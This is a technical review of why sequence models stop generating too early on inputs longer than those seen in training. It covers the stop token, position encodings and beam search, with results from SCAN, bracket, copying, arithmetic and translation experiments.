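A failed test would be harder to interpret, partly because of a training technique called label smoothing. Training normally pushes a network to give the correct token all of the probability. Zavoral and colleagues instead set aside 10% of it, which standard label smoothing spreads evenly over the vocabulary. When the correct token is the stop token, this pushes the network to give a and b the same small probability. A network that treats step 41 as the end of the string may then give the two letters nearly equal probabilities, even if the correct letter could be read from its internal values. If the stop token were blocked, the choice between them would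 be close to random. The padded version has the same problem at positions 42 to 70, where the correct symbol in training was always d. A probe or brief retraining on slightly longer strings would be a useful second test.

### Larger models and repeated letters

Current commercial models have far more layers and training data, but they also make copying errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested several on binary strings from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, and every model became less accurate as the strings got longer. The paper suggests the models may have learned a copying rule that works only within a certain range of lengths. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models stopped early, ran on too long or lost their place.

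Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copied random strings of the 26 lowercase letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of a single letter. Length alone therefore can't explain the errors. Transformers often copy by finding where the last few symbols occurred in the input and writing the symbol that came next. This works well when every short stretch of the input is unique. In a random string of 2,000 symbols, a given stretch of ten will almost never recur if the symbols are drawn from 26 letters, but it will recur about twice on average if the string is binary, so a model can easily continue from the wrong place.

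Copying a string of one repeated letter tests only when a model stops, because the next letter is always the same. Given strings of 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 models produced one output that was far too long, one that was too short and one that was empty. Blocking the stop token would reveal little here, because any model that kept repeating the letter would appear to have copied the string correctly.

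The same problem arises within the training range. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers on strings of 1 to 2,000 letters, a tenth of which consisted of a single repeated letter. They compared five standard ways of representing position. At 1,993 letters, four of the five averaged at least 96.9% on random strings, but none averaged more than 26% on strings of one repeated letter. A two-layer network that encoded each symbol's distance from the start of the string or the copy scored 100% on both kinds, so the training examples were enough to learn the task.

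Guo and colleagues also prove that some Transformers can't count the identical letters in a long enough run. The proof covers networks whose only information about position is an adjustment to attention that stops changing beyond a certain distance. It also assumes that the network adds up attention weights one at a time and rounds after each addition. Eventually, another identical letter changes nothing after rounding, so the network gives the same next-token probabilities as before. If it correctly writes the last letter of the copy, it must then write another where it should stop, and it will keep repeating the letter until its context window is full.

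## Blocking the stop token, and training without one

Zavoral and colleagues let their copying networks stop, but two earlier groups blocked the stop token in SCAN, a task in which networks turn commands into lists of robot actions. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test whether networks learn rules they can recombine.

### The SCAN task and its length split

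SCAN commands use 13 English words, and the answers use six actions: walk, run, jump, look, turn left and turn right. Each command has exactly one correct answer. "Jump left" means a left turn and then a jump. "Jump opposite left" means two left turns and a jump. "Jump around left" means a left turn and a jump, repeated four times, so the robot ends facing the way it started. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. "And" joins two phrases in order, while "after" reverses them, so "walk after run" means run, then walk.

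The grammar allows 102 phrases without "and" or "after". Any two can be joined in either order by either word, which gives

102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

No command has more than nine words, but the answers range from 1 to 48 actions. In the length split, the training set contains all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions. The test set contains the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. Every word in the test commands also occurs in training, so a network that had learned what each word does could work out the longer answers.

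Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent network configurations and trained each one five times. When they split the commands at random, the best configuration got 99.8% of new commands right. On the length split, the best one averaged 20.8%. It was a small GRU, a recurrent network with gates that control what its running summary keeps. The best configuration across all their experiments was an LSTM, a related design with a separate memory, but it scored only 13.8% on the length split.

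For almost every error, the network assigned a higher total probability to its wrong answer than to the correct one. Greedy decoding was therefore not the cause, and a more thorough search for the most probable output would not have helped.

### Lake and Baroni's forced-length test

To test whether the networks were simply stopping too soon, Lake and Baroni then blocked the stop token until each answer had the correct length.

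Supplying the correct length raised the GRU's accuracy from 20.8% to 60.2%, but the LSTM's only from 13.8% to 23.6%. Early stopping therefore accounted for a large share of the GRU's errors but a small share of the LSTM's. Even with the correct length, the GRU's accuracy fell from about 96% on answers of 24 actions to 23% on answers of 48.

### Three conditions

Blocking the stop token at test time cannot undo what the network learned from predicting it during training. Newman and colleagues therefore compared three conditions: stopping normally, blocking the stop token at test time, and training without it. In the last two, a length oracle cut the output.

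They also made new splits of SCAN with cutoffs from 24 to 40 actions, because the original training set lacks a pattern that most of the test commands contain. This table gives some of their results as the share of answers that were exactly right.

| Network | Longest training answer | Normal stopping | Blocked at test time | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
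| LSTM | 24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LSTM | 36 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Transformer | 22 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Transformer | 36 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The normal scores are not strictly comparable with those in the other two columns, because only the oracle supplies the correct length. A network with an oracle score of 0.57 is therefore not necessarily better than one with a normal score of 0.47.

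For a single network, though, the difference between normal and forced scores is the share of commands for which the network had every action right but stopped in the wrong place. Blocking the stop token never lowers the score, because if greedy decoding produces the whole correct answer and then stops, blocking changes none of those choices and the oracle cuts the output in the same place.

For the LSTM trained on up to 22 actions, that share was only about two points. Even when it had to continue, it could not write most of the answers correctly. A network of the same design trained without a stop token scored 0.61, which suggests that learning to stop caused many of the errors.

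The Transformer trained on the same commands never ended a test answer correctly, but for about half of the commands the ending was its only error. Leaving the stop token out of training raised the share with the right actions by only five points, so most of the remaining errors probably had another cause. When the training answers included up to 36 actions, all of the Transformer's errors came from the ending, while the LSTM also got some actions wrong.

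### How much the length oracle gives away

The pattern missing from the original training set, as in "walk around left thrice", means making the same turn and move twelve times in a row. There are eight phrases of this kind, one for each combination of walk, run, jump or look with left or right. The grammar makes it possible to count how often they occur in the test set:

| Position of the missing pattern | Commands | Share of test set |
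|---|---|---|
| Absent | 776 | 20% |
| Alone, or only in the phrase carried out last | 1,512 | 39% |
| Only in the phrase carried out first | 1,504 | 38% |
| In both phrases | 128 | 3% |

When the pattern comes last, a network doesn't have to count to twelve. It can keep turning and walking until the oracle cuts the output. When the pattern comes first, the network has to count, because it must switch to the second phrase at the right moment. A network that handled only the first two groups in the table would score

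(776 + 1,512) / 3,920 ≈ 58%.

This is close to the scores of 0.61 and 0.58 for the two networks trained without a stop token, and to the GRU's 60.2%. With a cutoff of 24, the same reasoning predicts 54%, and the scores were 0.57 and 0.54.

The match could be a coincidence, since the published scores are not broken down in this way. But Newman and colleagues attribute the success of the LSTM trained without a stop token to its repeating the last few actions when necessary. One of their examples requires twelve pairs of "turn right, jump", followed by twelve of "turn left, run". This LSTM wrote eight of the first pair, the correct number for "twice", and then filled the rest with sixteen of the second.

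Repetition can't explain all of the GRU's correct answers. All 128 commands that need 48 actions contain the pattern in both phrases, so the GRU must have counted correctly in the 23% it got right.

The same issue affects the Transformer's perfect score at a cutoff of 36. Only 384 commands remain in that test set, and all end with one turn-and-move pair repeated eight or twelve times. The score shows that the Transformer could produce the right actions and switch from the first phrase to the second at the right point. It stopped too early, but it may also have been unable to identify where the last phrase should end.

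The missing pattern may also explain a result that Lake and Baroni found striking. Under normal stopping, their LSTM's accuracy dropped sharply between answers of 25 and 26 actions. Every 26-action command contains the missing pattern, but more than half of the 25-action commands don't, so the drop may have less to do with length than it seems.

### Later results on SCAN

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, repeated the experiment with slightly deeper Transformers. Networks that represented each token's absolute position, the usual method, also scored 0.00 at cutoffs of 33, 36 and 40. Networks that instead represented the distance between tokens scored 1.00 at six of the seven cutoffs from 27 upwards, and 0.94 at the other. These networks were trained with a stop token and ended their own outputs without an oracle.

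A Transformer can therefore learn to predict the stop token and still write longer answers. Csordás and colleagues argue that absolute positions are the main cause of early stopping in these networks. Their success also shows that the training examples contain enough information for a model to learn where a long answer should end.

At the lowest cutoffs, 22 and 24, the same networks scored only 0.20 and 0.12. These scores match the share of test commands without the missing pattern, 20% and 12.5%. The simplest explanation is that the networks could end long answers correctly but could not produce a combination they had never seen. Without an oracle to cut the output, endless repetition did not raise their scores.

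The original split remains difficult. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that a system trained on randomly generated grammars was nearly perfect on every SCAN split, while Transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer answers. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two much larger pretrained models on the original split. Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.9% and Qwen-2.5-7B 18.4%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the best scores to 23.4% and 22.7%.

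Fu and Liu also sampled ten answers per command. With every training method they used, at least one of the ten was correct for only about 24% of commands. They did not report results with the stop token blocked, so it is unclear what caused the remaining errors. The share of commands without the missing pattern is again not far below these scores, which suggests that unfamiliar combinations still cause a large share of the errors.

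### Brackets ten times longer

SCAN tests early stopping and unfamiliar combinations together. Newman and colleagues avoided this by using strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ). They used two types of bracket and limited the nesting to a depth of four, six or eight, so an LSTM never has to remember more than eight open brackets, however long the string. All their networks closed brackets perfectly on new strings within the training range.

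In this test, a network reads a correct string and predicts the next symbol at each point. Wherever a closing bracket is allowed, the network gets credit if it gives the right type more than 80% of the total probability it assigns to closing brackets. If the two types together have a probability of 20%, the right one needs more than 16%. The stop probability isn't part of this calculation, so Newman and colleagues didn't need to block the stop token. To keep easy cases from dominating, they calculated accuracy separately for each distance between an opening bracket and its partner, then averaged the results.

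| Maximum depth | Training length | Test length | Trained with a stop token | Trained without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

These results are better evidence than the SCAN results that training on the stop token can damage the content. The bracket task has no oracle that could reward repetition, and its long strings contain no new bracket types and nest no deeper. By the behavioural definition, the networks trained with a stop token cannot close many of the brackets.

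The networks trained without a stop token also made errors, and Newman and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned another cue to length. Every training string ended with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets were more common near the end. When the researchers cut a random number of symbols from the end of each training string, the score rose to 1.0 at all three depths. An LSTM of this size can therefore handle strings ten times longer than those in training if its training doesn't teach it where strings end.

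However, the setup probably encouraged the networks to track length. A bracket string can end whenever no brackets are open, but the training set contained only long strings. At a depth of four, a string with no open brackets never ended at symbol 40 but could end at symbol 100. To predict the stop token well, a network therefore had to combine the state of the brackets with the position in the string. Training may encourage networks to track length less when the content alone shows that a text is complete.

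### Length manifolds

Newman and colleagues plotted the networks' hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. The first two directions captured 68% of the variation in the bracket network trained with a stop token and 62% in the one trained without.

As a network reads a bracket, its state jumps from one cluster to another. In the network trained with a stop token, the clusters are stretched. Newman and colleagues call these stretched clusters "length manifolds" because a state's position within its cluster reflects how long the string is.

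Their proposed explanation has three steps:

1. The network has to know its position to predict the stop token, so it stores position alongside the open brackets.
2. A jump between clusters depends on the current state, and training teaches the network to make these jumps only from positions within the training range.
3. On a longer string, the state drifts to the edge of the familiar region or beyond it. The next bracket then sends it to the wrong place, and the network loses track of what is open.

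Earlier work on translation, cited by Newman and colleagues, gives some independent support for the first step. It found that LSTMs kept something like a counter that went up as they read a sentence and down as they generated its translation. Networks trained without a stop token also had some stretched clusters, perhaps because the training strings had extra closing brackets near their ends.

### Length attractors

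In SCAN, the LSTM's states clustered by next action, with one more cluster, called the length attractor, for stopping. The states probably got stuck there because nothing follows the stop token in training, so the network never learns to leave that cluster. If an experimenter blocks the token, the network has to choose an action from a state that normally means the answer is complete.

When Newman and colleagues fed the LSTM the correct answer to a 48-action command, its state reached the stopping cluster only at action 33, so it was not simply counting to 22 and stopping. They take this as a sign that the LSTM could go somewhat beyond its training range, but that the attractor suppressed this ability.

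In another case, the LSTM failed before action 22. The command "look around left thrice" needs 24 actions, but with the stop token blocked, the LSTM wrote only the first 16 correctly and then mixed looks with unrequested jumps. Those 16 actions are the correct output for "look around left twice", which did occur in training. The stopping state may therefore depend on completing a familiar phrase as well as on length.

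Tracking position is not harmful in itself. The LSTM trained without a stop token also showed signs of it in SCAN, where the task requires some counting. To follow "turn left twice and walk around right thrice", a network has to keep count of its turns before it can move on. Unlike the LSTM trained with a stop token, this one had no stopping cluster in its states where it could get stuck.

Newman and colleagues suggest that this might also explain why forcing helped Lake and Baroni's small GRU so much more than the LSTMs. GRUs are less efficient at counting, so they may be less likely to develop a length attractor. The researchers did not test this idea.

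### What the plots can prove

In the bracket-task experiment, Newman and colleagues changed whether the network had to predict the stop token, and its accuracy on long strings changed too. This is good evidence that the stop token caused some of the errors. The plots, which are meant to show how it did so, are much weaker evidence.

In SCAN, most of the variation lay outside the two plotted directions, so a state that seems to stay still may be moving in a direction the plot leaves out. The plots also show only that unusual states and wrong predictions occur together. The unusual states might cause the errors, or both might have a common cause.

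In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how far such simplifications can be trusted. They trained small Transformers on bracket strings and reduced some of the internal values to a few main directions. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training. On new structures, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The directions that matter most on familiar inputs can therefore leave out what a network uses on unfamiliar ones, such as strings deliberately made longer than those in training.

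A causal test has to change the hidden states or the way they develop. Newman and colleagues proposed, but left for future work, training networks with a penalty whenever a classifier could read the position from their hidden states. If such networks kept the stop token but handled longer strings, that would support the explanation.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) reports a related experiment on newer recurrent language models, though it did not study the stop token. These models normally start each training text from a state of all zeros, so training covers only the states that short texts produce. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training from other starting states. Random noise helped the larger models little, but the final state from a different text worked well. After 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training,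 models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens could predict text well up to 32,000 tokens.

The same method improved copying. After training on strings of 50 to 100 symbols, a model correctly copied 27% of the symbols in strings of 300. Starting from the final states of other strings raised this to 47%.

These results support the second and third steps of the explanation, since practice on unfamiliar states reduced the errors on long texts. They also suggest that having to predict the stop token may be one of several reasons a network overfits to its training lengths. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that their models lost the ability to handle long texts only after extended training, and *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports a similar decline in Transformers.

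### Translation from German to English

Removing the stop token helps translation much less. Newman and colleagues took 500,000 sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings and trained systems only on pairs whose English sentence was short. They tested the systems on longer sentences. The table gives BLEU scores (higher is better).

| System | Longest training sentence | Within range, normal stopping | Longer, normal stopping | Longer, blocked at test time | Longer, absent from training |
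|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10 | 25.25 | 1.75 | 4.64 | 5.14 |
| LSTM | 25 | 28.14 | 16.19 | 20.34 | 20.12 |
| Transformer | 10 | 24.91 | 1.27 | 4.87 | 4.65 |
| Transformer | 25 | 28.75 | 13.32 | 17.14 | 17.39 |

When trained on sentences of up to 10 tokens, the LSTM lost 23.5 points on longer sentences. Blocking the stop token recovered 2.9 of those points, or about 12%. With training sentences of up to 25 tokens, the loss was smaller, and blocking the stop token recovered about 35% of it. Most of the loss remained in both cases, so these systems were largely unable to translate the longer sentences.

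Early stopping does not account for all of the recovered points. Blocking the stop token and cutting the output at the best-scoring point also raised the LSTM's score on sentences of up to 10 tokens, from 25.25 to 26.42, so a similar amount of the gain on longer sentences may come from the choice of where to cut.

Leaving the stop token out of training made no consistent difference compared with blocking it at test time. On longer sentences, the change ranged from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 1.32 across the two designs and three cutoffs. Newman and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the subtler cues to length in real sentences.

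Limited training data is another likely cause. The systems restricted to 10 tokens had about 61,000 training pairs, compared with 268,000 for those restricted to 25. Sentences of up to 10 words also contain fewer subordinate clauses and other long constructions. In the bracket task, a network can learn everything it needs for long strings from short ones, but this is not true of language.

The hidden states don't help us choose between these explanations. In the translation systems, the first two directions captured only 3% of the variation, and Newman and colleagues did not publish the plots.

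### Ending the output without a stop token

A network trained without a stop token can't be used on its own, and the length oracle can't replace the token outside an experiment because it needs the correct answer. Newman and colleagues therefore asked whether a separate component could decide when to stop.

For brackets, their linear classifier for possible endings could do this job. It was always right within the training range. On strings ten times longer, its accuracy at depths of four, six and eight was 0.92, 1.0 and 1.0 for networks trained without a stop token, and 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 for those trained with one.

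The second set of figures is less impressive than it looks, because most positions are not possible endings. The procedure that generated the strings opens or closes a bracket with equal probability, except when no bracket is open or the nesting has reached its limit. As a result, no bracket is open at about one position in 8 with a nesting limit of four, one in 12 with a limit of six, and one in 16 with a limit of eight. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 88%, 92% and 94% of the time. For networks trained with a stop token, the probe beat this baseline by only about three points. The perfect scores at limits of six and eight show much more clearly that the networks trained without one still stored whether a string could end.

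For brackets, then, a network could learn the content without a stop token and leave the ending to a classifier. The classifier finds only the points where a string may end, but that is enough for brackets, because bracket strings have many such points and any of them will do. In SCAN, however, the right ending depends on the command. For example, the first 16 actions of "walk around left thrice" are a complete answer to "walk around left twice".

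Newman and colleagues found no equally simple solution for SCAN or translation. They suggest that a network might track which parts of the input its output has covered, and stop when none are left. When it stopped would then depend on how much of the task remained, regardless of the output's length.

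## How position encoding and training lengths set the stopping point

To stop when its input runs out, a network must track its position in the input. Recurrent networks can do this because they read the input in order. In a Transformer, attention on its own treats the input as an unordered collection of tokens, so most designs add a position encoding.

### Absolute and relative positions

An absolute encoding gives every position i its own vector p_i and adds it to the vector e_i of the token at that position:

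x_i = e_i + p_i.

The letter a at position 12 therefore enters the network as a different list of numbers from the letter a at position 41.

A relative encoding leaves the token vectors alone and adjusts attention according to how far apart two tokens are. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, describe a common form in which the attention score between positions i and j is

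q_i · k_j + b(i, j).

The first term compares the contents of the two positions, and b usually depends only on the distance i − j. In one simple version, b = −r|i − j| for a fixed r, so nearby tokens get more weight.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a network learns to copy from strings of two or three letters. The table shows what two possible rules would produce.

| Input | Stop when the input runs out | Stop when the input runs out or after three letters |
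|---|---|---|
| ab (training) | ab | ab |
| bab (training) | bab | bab |
| babba (test) | babba | bab |

Both rules fit the training strings perfectly, but the position encoding can favour one of them. With an absolute encoding, the vector for step 4 occurs in training only when the correct token is the stop token, so the network can get that step right from the position alone. When the training strings have 31 to 40 letters, the same is true of step 41.

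A relative encoding has no vector for step 41, so this shortcut is less direct. But a network with relative positions could still learn the wrong rule, because the distance back to the first output symbol shows how much the network has written.

### Relative positions on SCAN

Csordás and colleagues found that Transformers with relative positions could end long answers on SCAN without help. Their networks were deeper than Newman and colleagues' but had 30% fewer parameters. They also tried Universal Transformers, which reuse the same weights in every layer. The table compares median exact-match scores over five runs at four cutoffs. Only the networks in the third column had help with the ending.

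| Longest training answer | Newman: absolute, normal stopping | Newman: absolute, forced to the right length | Csordás: absolute, normal stopping | Csordás: relative, normal stopping | Csordás: relative Universal, normal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 26 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

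At a cutoff of 28, the absolute network still got actions wrong in 43% of its answers when forced to the right length. The relative networks got every answer right without being forced. Relative positions therefore seem to have improved the actions as well as the stopping. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the gain, because Csordás and colleagues did not force their own absolute networks to continue. They base their claim that absolute positions are the main cause of the stopping problem on scores that measure actions and stopping together.

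The encoding mattered less on CFQ, where networks translate English questions into database queries. On queries longer than those in training, switching to relative positions raised the standard Transformer's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.64 and the Universal Transformer's from 0.77 to 0.81. Sharing weights between layers, as the Universal Transformer does, made a bigger difference.

### Correct lookups that end too soon

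Dubois, Dagan and colleagues (2019), in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, changed how a recurrent network finds its place in the input. Their task uses six lookup tables, each of which maps every three-bit string to a three-bit string. Suppose table t1 maps both 000 and 110 to 110, and t2 maps 110 to 100. The correct output for "000 t1 t1 t2 ." is then "000 110 110 100", followed by the stop token. The networks trained on inputs with one to four tables and were tested on five to nine. Each step depends only on the previous result and the next table, so longer inputs require no new skill except continuing for more steps.

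The new mechanism, location attention, places a bell curve over the input and centres it at

μ_t = ρ_1 × (previous position) + ρ_2 / (n − 1) + ρ_3.

Positions run from 0 to 1, n is the number of input tokens, and the network computes the three weights ρ at each step. Setting ρ_1 and ρ_2 to 1 and ρ_3 to 0 moves the centre one token to the right. These weights are the same for the second table and the ninth, so the network never has to output a position that was absent from its training data.

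Dubois and colleagues scored each output twice, once as a whole and once only up to the stop token. When the input grew by three tables, the strongest rival attention mechanism fell from 100% to 0% on the whole-output score. Location attention also lost accuracy, but much less. Up to the stop token, location attention's outputs were always correct. The network often managed a couple of steps beyond its training range, then stopped before the last table. They suggest that the decoder, the part that generates the output, has an internal counter that raises the stop probability after the longest training length.

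The second score is a prefix check, so a network that applies five of nine tables correctly and stops gets full credit. Nobody forced these networks to continue, but they could probably have gone further, because the remaining steps use the same six tables.

Results were weaker on two harder versions of the task, one that listed the tables in reverse order and one that put irrelevant tables before a start marker. A version of the network that combined location with content got at most 40% of whole outputs right with one extra table and at most 5% with two. Up to the stop token, it coped well with longer inputs in the version with irrelevant tables, but only a little in the reversed version. Early stopping can account for much of the failure with irrelevant tables, but the failure with reversed tables also involved wrong content.

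Location attention helped the network find the right table but did not fix its early stopping. In SCAN, relative positions fixed both problems. The difference may arise because Dubois and colleagues kept a recurrent decoder, which can count its own steps regardless of the attention mechanism.

### When stopping explains few of the errors

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) measured how often early stopping could explain networks' failures to carry out nested string instructions such as "repeat", "reverse" and "swap". Training inputs contained up to eight instructions and test inputs at least nine. They counted how many wrong outputs were contained in the correct answer, as an output would be if it were correct but stopped too early.

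| Network | Exact match | Wrong outputs contained in the right answer | Score if all of those were completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.30 | 22% | 0.45 |
| Convolutional | 0.31 | 6% | 0.35 |
| Transformer | 0.50 | 8% | 0.54 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For the LSTM, it is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.22. Even on this generous assumption, more than half of the LSTM's answers would be wrong, and Hupkes and colleagues conclude that early stopping exists but is not the main problem. Their count would miss outputs that both contained an error and stopped too early, as well as any damage that training on the stop token had done to the content.

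The test also measures more than length. Training inputs had up to 53 tokens, while test inputs averaged about 33, so many test inputs were no longer than some in training. They were harder mainly because they combined more instructions. Too little training also lowered scores. Csordás and colleagues raised the Transformer's score from 0.50 to 0.65 by making about 237 passes through the training data instead of 25. Their Universal Transformer reached 0.78 with absolute positions and 0.85 with relative ones.

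### Addition without a stop token

Arithmetic makes it easier to see which part of an answer is wrong. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to add numbers of up to five digits. These networks have no stop token and instead fill a fixed number of output positions all at once. Positions after the last digit hold padding, so predicting padding too soon is equivalent to stopping early.

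With absolute position encoding, the best network got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the ten-digit sums. With relative position encoding, the best scores were 99.9% on ten digits, 98.3% on fifteen and 21.3% on twenty.

In a version of addition without carries, the networks with absolute position encoding usually got the leftmost five digits of a longer answer right and the rest wrong. All slots beyond the fifth had held padding in training, so the networks may have written padding there again. They may instead have written wrong digits. Jelassi and colleagues report the accuracy of each slot but not what the wrong slots contained.

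Indirect evidence suggests that changes in answer length matter. When a network with absolute position encoding was asked for only the last three digits of a sum, every answer had the same length, and the network got 79.3% of ten-digit problems right. But this task also depends on only the last three digits of each number, which makes the calculation shorter.

Jelassi and colleagues examined a network with relative position encoding that solved 57% of twenty-digit sums. Its errors were mistakes in calculation rather than early endings. The wrong answers usually had only a few incorrect digits, mostly in the first two places, and nearly all came from sums with at least three carries.

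### Adding a few long examples

Networks with relative position encodings, trained to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers, failed on every six-digit problem. Jelassi and colleagues replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with 35-digit problems, a method they call train set priming. The network then reached almost 100% accuracy on both five-digit and 35-digit problems. Fewer than 25 long examples did not work, although ten were enough when the target was six digits.

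The training set had only fifty long multiplication examples, but the network went through it about 1,500 times, so it practised on 35-digit problems some 75,000 times. The small number of examples therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network already had the ability. When the researchers trained on short problems first and added long ones afterwards, the network needed about 1,000 long examples and lost its ability to solve the short ones. That procedure is closer to the brief-retraining test for a hidden ability, and its result gives less support to the "unwilling" explanation.

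The new ability was also tied to particular lengths. A network primed with 35-digit problems did not learn the lengths in between, and one primed with even lengths worked only on even lengths. With 500 examples spread over lengths from 6 to 35, accuracy exceeded 95% at every length. The networks seem to have learned something specific to each length. If the long examples had only removed a tendency to stop early, success at 32 and 34 digits should have carried over to 33. Jelassi and colleagues do not say, however, whether the failures at odd lengths were wrong digits or misplaced padding.

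### Large differences between training runs

Zhou and colleagues trained Transformers to add numbers of 1 to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order, so that each step needs only two digits and a carry, and gave digits in the same place the same label. Without the reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The labels help the network find the right pair of digits. They may also help it stop, because it can look for the last label in the question instead of counting its output.

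The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. It used an encoding called FIRE, which scales the distance between two tokens by the position of the later one:

b(i, j) = f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i))).

Here f is a small learned network, ψ is a logarithmic function that grows with distance, and L is a learned threshold. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the text becomes, and the first token has a value close to 1 once i is large. Zhou and colleagues combined FIRE with randomised positions, which draws the position numbers in training from a much larger range while keeping their order, so position 41 no longer coincides with the end of the longest answers.

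The other nine runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect within the training range, but their scores on 100-digit sums varied greatly, and two were close to zero. In a second experiment, with three sets of starting weights and five data orders, the order of the data alone could change the result. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run. A comparison based on the best of ten runs therefore shows what an encoding can achieve, not how a typical network will perform. Larger networks did not solve this problem. A network with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums and beat one with 268 million.

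The range of training lengths had a stronger effect. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer sums. Those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits generalised to about 25, 45 and 100 digits respectively.

Excluding the two runs near zero, more than 90% of FIRE's wrong 100-digit answers had a single wrong digit, so few of them ended early. Zhou and colleagues report that networks in the other three setups systematically failed to find the start or end of the sum and stopped too soon. They do not count these cases, and because they did not block the stop token, it is unclear whether the missing digits would have been right. Two of these setups used relative encodings and the third used no position encoding, so early stopping can occur without absolute positions. This limits how far the SCAN result generalises.

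### Recent tests that score the ending separately

Some newer measures still mix the two kinds of error. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) scores addition digit by digit after removing the end marker, cutting long answers to four digits and padding short ones with zeros on the left. If the correct sum is 1234 and a network stops after 123, its answer becomes 0123, and all four digits count as wrong. If the network writes the digits in reverse and makes the same early stop, after 432, its answer becomes 0234, and only one digit counts as wrong.

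*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a model that was trained on four-symbol sequences and answered a five-symbol query with four symbols. The match suggests that the training lengths affected where the model stopped, but it does not show that the four symbols were correct.

*Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis (Cheng, 2025), assesses whether a model's content is right separately from whether it stops in the right place. Cheng generated 1,382 small tasks on binary strings and trained six-layer Transformers on a sample of them, using strings of 21 to 30 symbols. Exact match was 0% outside that range. When Cheng supplied the correct length, the content was right in 13% of cases. In these cases the models had written the correct answer and then kept going, which is the opposite of early stopping.

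Supplying the length may again have made some tasks too easy. For example, one task this method can express is to repeat the input's most common symbol until the output is as long as the input. A model that repeated the right symbol forever would get full marks once its output was cut to the supplied length, even though it had learned nothing about where to stop.

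## Why translation systems give short outputs the highest score

The networks in the copying, SCAN and addition experiments stopped early on inputs longer than those in training. Translation systems can also favour outputs that are too short, even when the input sentence is of ordinary length. This happens when the decoding algorithm searches for the output with the highest total probability, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one.

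Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, counting the stop token, and the system gives each of them a probability of 0.6. The whole translation then has a probability of

0.6^20 ≈ 0.000037.

If each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.6, and the stop token has a probability of 0.0001 at the first step, the empty output is almost three times as probable as the translation. At 0.6 per token, any translation of 19 tokens or more is less probable than the empty output. Greedy decoding would never choose the empty output, because it compares only the first-step probabilities, 0.0001 and 0.6. Sampling would produce it about once in 10,000 attempts. The remaining probability of 0.9999 is spread over so many longer outputs that each of them may be less probable than the empty one.

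### How a wider beam shortens translations

Most translation systems use beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs at once. At each step, the algorithm extends every unfinished candidate by every token in the vocabulary, then keeps the k most probable results, where k is the beam width. A beam width of 1 is greedy decoding. Candidates that already end in the stop token stay in the comparison unchanged. In a common version, the search ends when the most probable candidate is finished.

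Koehn and Knowles reported in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that translation quality fell once the beam passed a certain width, even though a wider beam finds outputs with higher probability. That width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, show how this happens with a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. At the first step, the empty output ranked 622nd among the candidates, so only a beam at least that wide would keep it. By the third step, the correct translation was already less probable than the empty output, and its probability could only fall further with each later step.

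One Russian–English system had a BLEU score of 24.9 with a beam width of 10 and 3.7 with a width of 1,000. At the larger width, its translations were 31% as long as the human ones, and 37.3% of them were empty. On sentences of up to ten words, the wider beam lowered the score by less than two points. Some of the loss comes from translations that aren't empty. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) reports that most of the loss with wide beams comes from translations that match the start of a longer candidate but end too soon.

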